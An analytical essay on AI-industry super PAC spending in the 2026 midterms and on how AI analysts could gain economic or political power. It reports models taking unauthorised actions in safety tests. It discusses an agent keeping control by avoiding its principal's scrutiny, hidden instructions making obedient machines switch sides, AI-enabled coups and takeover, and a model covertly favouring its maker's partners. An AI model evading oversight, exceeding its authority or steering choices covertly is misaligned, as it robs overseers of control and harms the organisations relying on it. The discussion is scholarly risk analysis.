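AI investors and companies tried a more familiar method in the American congressional elections of November 2026, giving money mainly to two networks of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited amounts on federal elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. One network, Leading the Future, supports light national regulation that would override state laws on AI, while the other, Public First, supports stricter rules and would let states keep their own.

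A few donors supplied most of the money. Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles official filings. Four people had given 99% of this: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna ($12.5 million each). The committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission (2026) shows it still had $51.1 million in the bank. On the other side, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

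| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against candidates, from official filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Wider estimate of spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

The first figure for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed (2026), a project that tracks political spending. The first figure for Public First is the sum of Transformer's totals for two committees, $18.5 million for Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million for Defending Our Values. The wider estimates and the race results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published while some results were still unknown. Public First supplied its own estimate. The wider estimates may include transfers to other groups and issue advertisements.

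The filings may also hide who received the money. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two of Leading the Future's committees paid suppliers through shell companies.

Leading the Future aimed to put grateful or cautious people into Congress, not to persuade voters about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that the group's advertisements would cover subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if this meant leaving out AI. Both networks spent most of their money in primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Fewer people vote in primaries, and many know little about the candidates, so advertising should have a larger effect.

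Their biggest fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was running. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts Leading the Future's spending against him at $8.2 million, while Public First's side spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which cites CNBC. If a dollar spent for him had helped as much as a dollar spent against him hurt, the spending should have helped him overall. Attacks may work better than praise, he might have lost by more without the help, or neither side's money may have made much difference.

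### Wins and influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the difference doesn't show that its money worked better. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 98% chance of winning anyway and the other eight had a 30% chance, it could expect about 42 wins even if its advertisements had no effect.

A large victory can be just as misleading. In a Republican primary in Montana, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $877,000 supporting his opponent (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). To decide the race, the advertisements would have had to switch at least 15% of all voters from him to his opponent, which seems unlikely. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments on political advertisements, mostly from the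 2016 presidential campaign, and found consistently small effects. Advertising may do more for a little-known candidate in a primary, but switching 15% of voters would still be extraordinary.

Two committees in the Leading the Future network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Her defeat doesn't prove that the money had no effect. The whole country was moving towards the Democrats, and the network may have stepped in because she was already in trouble. Estimating the effect would require comparing her with a similar candidate in similar trouble who received no such support.

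Even a candidate who owes her victory to a donor may not do what the donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, whom it also supported, is closer to the group's position, but he may have been so before it spent anything.

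The spending could also have influenced politicians who received none of it. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might drop her own AI bill. Counts of wins and losses would not capture this effect. But the attack on Bores also brought in money for the other side, and Greg Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

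Voters' opinions limit what such threats can achieve. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the AI industry's money. He works for a group that favours regulation, but he has a point, since a donor's advertisements help a candidate only if they win more votes than supporting the donor's cause loses.

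Money is probably more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block it with 41 of the 100 senators, while supporters also need the House and normally the president. But the national law that Leading the Future wants, which would override the states' rules, needs 60 votes too. If each side can find 41 senators to block the other, the state laws will stay in force.

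## What changes when the analyst is a machine

An AI model has neither the money of the midterm campaign donors nor the votes of the senators they hoped to influence, so what its analysis achieves depends heavily on who uses it.

### One model, three users

Suppose premise 1 is true and a new model analyses better than any person. A stranger with $10,000, a large bank and a country's finance ministry all start using it on the same day.

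| User | What it already has | What the model adds | What still limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | $10,000 | Small profitable trades, business ideas | Little capital, no customers, no reputation |
| Bank | Capital, customers, a licence, private loan records | Fewer bad loans, better large trades | Capacity, rival banks, regulators |
| Finance ministry | Authority to collect taxes, confidential tax records | More tax collected, better forecasts of what a policy will do | Parliament, courts, voters |

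The stranger may earn the highest percentage return, because her trades are too small to move prices. If the model earns her 40% a year, her $10,000 becomes about $290,000 in ten years. At that rate she would need 41 years to reach $10 billion, and long before then her trades would be large enough to move prices, which would slow her down. A bank that invests $10 billion and earns two percentage points more than before gains an extra $200 million in the first year. Although nobody can plan on it, a few strangers will do far better, like the developer who made a fortune on Kalshi.

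She could also let the model run a business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a start-up's attempt to do this with an agent, an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent got $350, a computer, an email address, a working iPhone app with 61 users and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. In 24 hours it took 1,129 actions, gained five users and earned nothing. It made some good changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The headline puts the loss at $447, although the balances in the article fell by only $99.50. One day is a very short trial, and OpenAI has since released newer models, but the agent also started with hardly any customers, which are a complementary asset.

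The bank can combine the model with records of its own past loans, which the stranger can't get. If the bank loses 1% a year on $100 billion of loans and the model helps it avoid a tenth of those losses, it saves $100 million a year. Regulators still limit how much it can lend.

The finance ministry already has political power, and the model helps it use that power better. Suppose $20 billion in tax goes unpaid each year, and the model helps officials collect a tenth of it. The ministry then raises another $2 billion a year without having to win customers. But the minister can't keep the money, courts can overturn the ministry's demands, and parliament decides on new taxes.

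If everyone has the model, the stranger's trading profits mostly disappear, because other traders find the same mispriced contracts. She still gains as a customer. In a dispute with her landlord, she can get legal advice as good as his, which helps her more than him because he could already afford a lawyer. The bank's rivals also make fewer bad loans, so competition passes much of the saving to borrowers. Taxpayers use the model to find legal ways of paying less, which may cancel part of the ministry's $2 billion. But the ministry can then ask parliament to close the loopholes, and having the model doesn't give anyone else the authority to collect taxes.

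### Copies, speed and cost

A company can copy an AI analyst but not a human one. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that a company with enough computing power can run a million copies of one outstanding AI engineer, or copy a whole team whose members work well together. Copying strengthens premise 4 because the company can use this month's profit to run more analysts next month, whereas a company that employs people has to find and train them.

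Copies add less when they all work on the same question, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If one forecaster's typical error is e, and the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ, their average forecast has a typical error of

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose a single forecaster typically misses by 10 percentage points. Averaging 100 independent forecasters cuts the typical miss to one point, but averaging 100 copies of the same machine, with errors correlated at 0.8, cuts it only to about nine. So copying a machine analyst helps far more with 100 separate jobs than with one difficult judgement.

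Speed mainly supports premise 3, since the first trader to reach a conclusion usually gets most of the profit from it. Speed matters less when analysis is a small part of the work. If analysis takes 20 days of a 100-day project, a model that analyses a thousand times faster shortens the project only to just over 80 days.

An analyst's knowledge of many fields supports premise 2. To value a drug company, an investor has to understand clinical trials, patents and accounts. A biologist may be right that a drug works but miss that its patent expires soon after the trials end. Patel imagines a central model that absorbs everything its copies learn from customers and engineers, while a human chief executive sees mostly summaries.

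Low cost also supports premise 2, because it makes analysis worthwhile for small decisions. A café owner won't pay a consultant $5,000 to save $1,000 a year, but she might pay $5 for a model's advice. The best analysis could remain expensive, though. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for a model that ran the company, since one strategic insight could be worth billions. If more computing keeps improving decisions, a cheap model won't put the café owner on equal terms with Google.

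Someone who uses machines as analysts also doesn't have to recruit loyal staff, which strengthens premises 3 and 5. Employees ask for raises, take what they have learned to competitors and sometimes refuse orders. Patel argues that a company whose managers were all copies of one model would have no conflict between its interests and theirs. This assumes that the model does what the company wants, but recent models sometimes took unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. If one copy works against the company, the others may well do so too.

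### Law, owners and computing power

The law limits what a machine can do for itself, because it generally doesn't let a machine own property, make contracts in its own name or hold public office. TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic* describes OpenExecutive, free software that combines eight specialist agents into an artificial management team. The software can't sign documents for a company or accept responsibility, so a person has to do both.

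Luna, an AI agent that manages a San Francisco store, can choose staff only because the start-up Andon Labs is willing to employ them. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers and that Andon Labs is their legal employer, with guaranteed pay.

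A machine might get round the law by instructing a person who owns a company on its behalf. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern went further in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), arguing that an American could set up a limited liability company, write its rules so that it follows a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other scholars dispute that this would work. Even if it did, the company would need a bank willing to deal with it, and legislators could change the law.

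Machines depend on computing power too, which somebody has to pay for. Bottleneck Labs' agent read 320.7 million tokens in its one day of work, at the start-up's expense. At $1 per million tokens, this would have cost $321. Added to its other spending, that is more than the $350 the agent started with, so it would have run out of money before the day ended if it had paid for its own computing. The principal or the supplier can also switch a machine off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 when the government restricted it.

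Competition weakens premises 3 and 4 for machines as it does for people. A supplier can rent identical copies of one model to every firm in a market, whereas a skilled human trader's rivals can't also hire her.

### How much authority agents have

An agent could gain influence without any legal rights if the people who approve its decisions stopped checking them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A manager who always accepts her adviser's proposals has only formal authority.

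Surveys suggest that companies have kept formal authority with people. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted AI agents with only limited or routine tasks, and another 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work (Fortune, 2025). HFS Research found that the 505 large companies it surveyed were using agents to carry out work but had left decision rights and accountability largely unchanged.

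A report from PYMNTS (2026) suggests much faster change. In August 2025, almost none of the executives it surveyed would give AI significant autonomy, but by November nearly 40% of firms would allow some. Part of this jump may only reflect the difference between "significant" and "some". Among technology firms, 53.8% would give agents access and 30.8% would give them full access. These percentages match seven and four firms out of 13, so the group may have been very small.

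Real authority may be moving to machines faster than formal authority. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* describes a survey in which 72% of data chiefs said they would approve agents' critical decisions even when they couldn't review the reasons. Only 11% thought agents were ready for sensitive work such as hiring and regulatory compliance. If they do as they say, many of these executives will be responsible for decisions they don't control.

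*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether people still control decisions at companies that use agents for AI research. A company would list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run. It would then mix deliberately flawed proposals in with those from its agents and count how many the human approvers reject. If they rejected only five out of 100 rather than 95, their approval would be a formality and they would no longer control the decision. No AI company seems to have published such a figure.

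Records of what agents do are better evidence than surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Almost half of the actions were software work. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

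Anthropic also studied users of Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it.

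The share of an agent's actions that involve people is a poor measure of power. If an agent checks stock levels 99 times with approval and then chooses the supplier without it, people were involved in 99% of its actions but not in the most important decision. The classifications also came from Claude, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a trade was real or whether anyone reviewed the work afterwards.

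In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of business leaders expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports a more radical plan by the start-up Skyfall, which wants to buy a company and give an AI real authority to double its revenue. Skyfall would still own the company and could presumably dismiss the AI more easily than it could dismiss a human chief executive.

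### Companies run by machines

Patel argues in his essay that companies made up entirely of machines would outcompete the rest. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. A company of machines could copy its staff, methods and culture, so the most successful ones would multiply. Patel also uses Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because organising work internally can cost less than buying it on the market. If machines make internal coordination much cheaper, companies should become larger.

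This argument relies mainly on premise 4. In the equation dP/dt = rP, copying staff raises r, the growth rate. A company that grows 20% a year because it has to train people becomes about six times as large in ten years, while one that grows 50% a year by buying computing power becomes about 58 times as large. The faster-growing company doesn't need brilliant ten-year plans, which is an advantage if Barak and Edelman are right about the limits of long-range strategy. But its growth must slow once it has most of the customers in its industry, and if rivals copy their staff too, much of the gain will go to customers.

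Patel is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such companies would work, and he gives reasons to doubt that one of them would take over the economy. A company needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are working, and a very large one may lose touch with the market. Intellectual property would also become more valuable as labour became easier to copy. General Motors could create engineers as good as Tesla's, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's records of millions of hours of driving. This would favour companies that already own such records.

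Patel points out that the machine in charge would know almost everything about the company, while shareholders would know as little as they do now. Premise 3 would then depend on whether people outside the company could tell that its chief executive was still working for them.

### Ruling without many helpers

Even dictators need people to carry out their orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need by replacing soldiers and officials. They worry especially about systems loyal to a single leader, or that secretly serve someone other than their apparent owner, but also about a small group having exclusive use of the most capable models.

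Machines that always obey would make illegal orders easier to carry out. Suppose an order requires 1,000 people, each with a 99% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about one in 23,000. If machines replace all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. Real plots can survive some refusals, and people watch what others do before deciding, but the need to involve many people has still been a serious obstacle to plotters.

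This argument depends on premise 5 in an unusual way. A leader with enough machines could replace officials instead of persuading or paying them. But before she could start replacing people, she would need to command an army or a government, or at least control the models they use. An outsider with an equally good model would have no such command or control. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about presidents, generals and AI companies than about a brilliant analyst who starts without power.

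Machines that all use the same model also behave alike. A rule in that model against obeying illegal orders could stop the whole plot, but a hidden instruction could make them all switch sides at once. A leader who dismisses her human soldiers also loses the people who could have protected her from the machines. If the machines have aims of their own, she has removed most of the obstacles to their taking over.

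### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. These institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes, and staff the police and army. About 60% of America's national output pays for labour. If machines did most of the work, a government would lose much of its reason to educate its citizens or worry about their anger.

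Competition could push people out of decisions even if nobody wanted that. Suppose an insurer pays someone $5 to check each claim, and the check prevents an average of $3 in mistakes. An insurer that drops the check can charge less and win customers, so the others have to follow. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, since a country that insists on human decisions may fall behind its military rivals.

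Their historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of powerful groups and ignore everyone else. Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and most of its citizens still work and pay taxes. Its example therefore does not show what would happen if the state no longer needed them.

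This argument needs premise 1 to hold for nearly every kind of work. It also needs the reverse of premise 5, that losing economic power causes people to lose political power. It hardly needs premise 3, because people could lose influence no matter who kept the gains. Governments could tax the owners of machines and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

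*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This criticism has merit because people who lose their jobs keep their votes at first and can demand restrictions on AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) notes that the upheaval of the industrial revolution led all advanced economies to build welfare states. He fears that elites would have no reason to make such concessions again if machines could replace both workers and soldiers, though he treats this as an extreme possibility rather than a forecast. It seems voters would have to act while the economy and the army still needed them.

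### When thinking is not the scarce part

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, argues that a shortage of intelligence does not hold back economic growth. He recalls an engineer at an AI company suggesting that advanced AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want higher bills, water workers fear losing their jobs, businesses don't want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he writes, but would have "no way of overcoming" them.

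That claim goes too far when applied to implementation. A machine with money can hire people for physical work, as Luna did, and it can plan the digging so that fewer streets close at once. Machines may also reduce trial and error in design. Fukuyama thinks no amount of superintelligence could simulate how real objects behave, but he also praises AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes that scientists used to find through slow experiments. Engineers with better models would probably still need prototypes, but fewer.

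Consent is harder to supply. Suppose the water system would bring residents $100 million more than it cost to build, while its opponents would lose $60 million. A machine could work out how to compensate every opponent and leave the city $40 million better off. But the workers may not believe that the city will keep paying them once the pipes are laid, and the gangs may demand more. A court or someone with a good reputation has to guarantee the promise. Persuasion might help, but people could change their minds again before the work was finished.

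People may also want to keep making some decisions that a machine would make well. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people treated how much work an AI should do and who should make the important decisions as separate questions. They also valued taking part in some activities for their own sake. These are stated preferences, however, and the willingness of data chiefs to approve unexplained decisions suggests that people may give up control when checking is inconvenient.

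A government with enough obedient machines could use force instead of seeking consent. It could ignore the water workers and defeat the gangs, so if Davidson and colleagues are right, the scarcity that Fukuyama relies on could disappear, first for whoever already commanded the machines.

Better analysis can save land, energy and materials, but it can also enrich their owners. Suppose a house sells for $300,000, construction costs $180,000 and the architect's plan costs $20,000. Builders competing for a plot of land will pay up to $100,000 for it. If AI cuts the cost of the plan to $20 and nothing else changes, they will pay up to $119,980. The landowner gets the whole saving without using the AI. The gain from finding a copper deposit with AI may also go to a landowner, because somebody probably owns the land above it.

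Fukuyama's argument is about economic growth, but a machine could gain power without producing growth. A lack of pipes or political agreement would do little to stop a trader from profiting by learning of a frost before other traders do.

### The system, its principal and its maker

The AI system itself is the furthest from having economic or political power. Today's agents spend other people's money through other people's accounts. The evidence on real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, suggests that agents are more likely to gain influence through such control than through legal ownership. An agent whose proposals nobody checked could direct a company's money without owning any of it. It would keep that control only if it gave its principal no reason to look closely, and it would have power of its own only if its goals differed from its principal's.

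The principal gains most easily, because the law already treats the proceeds as theirs. But the bank and the finance ministry gain far more than the stranger, and most of the changes said to make analysis easier to turn into power also widen this gap. A company with valuable data gets more from copied analysts than one without, and only someone who commands soldiers can replace them with machines.

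The model's maker collects fees from all three users, even when their interests conflict. Carvalho suggests that dominant AI companies could cut off a country's access, which would be equivalent to a national strike, or harm firms they disliked. He acknowledges that this depends on how well the companies are protected from competition. If a country can switch to another supplier within a week, the threat is weak. Governments can also threaten the makers, as happened to Anthropic in June.

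A model's maker could have a less visible kind of influence that no human adviser has had, because one model can advise thousands of organisations at once. Suppose 10,000 organisations each let the same model choose a supplier for a $1 million contract, and in 1% of cases it wrongly chooses a business partner of its maker. The partner gains $100 million in contracts. Each organisation sees only the choice made for it, and 99% of those choices are unaffected.
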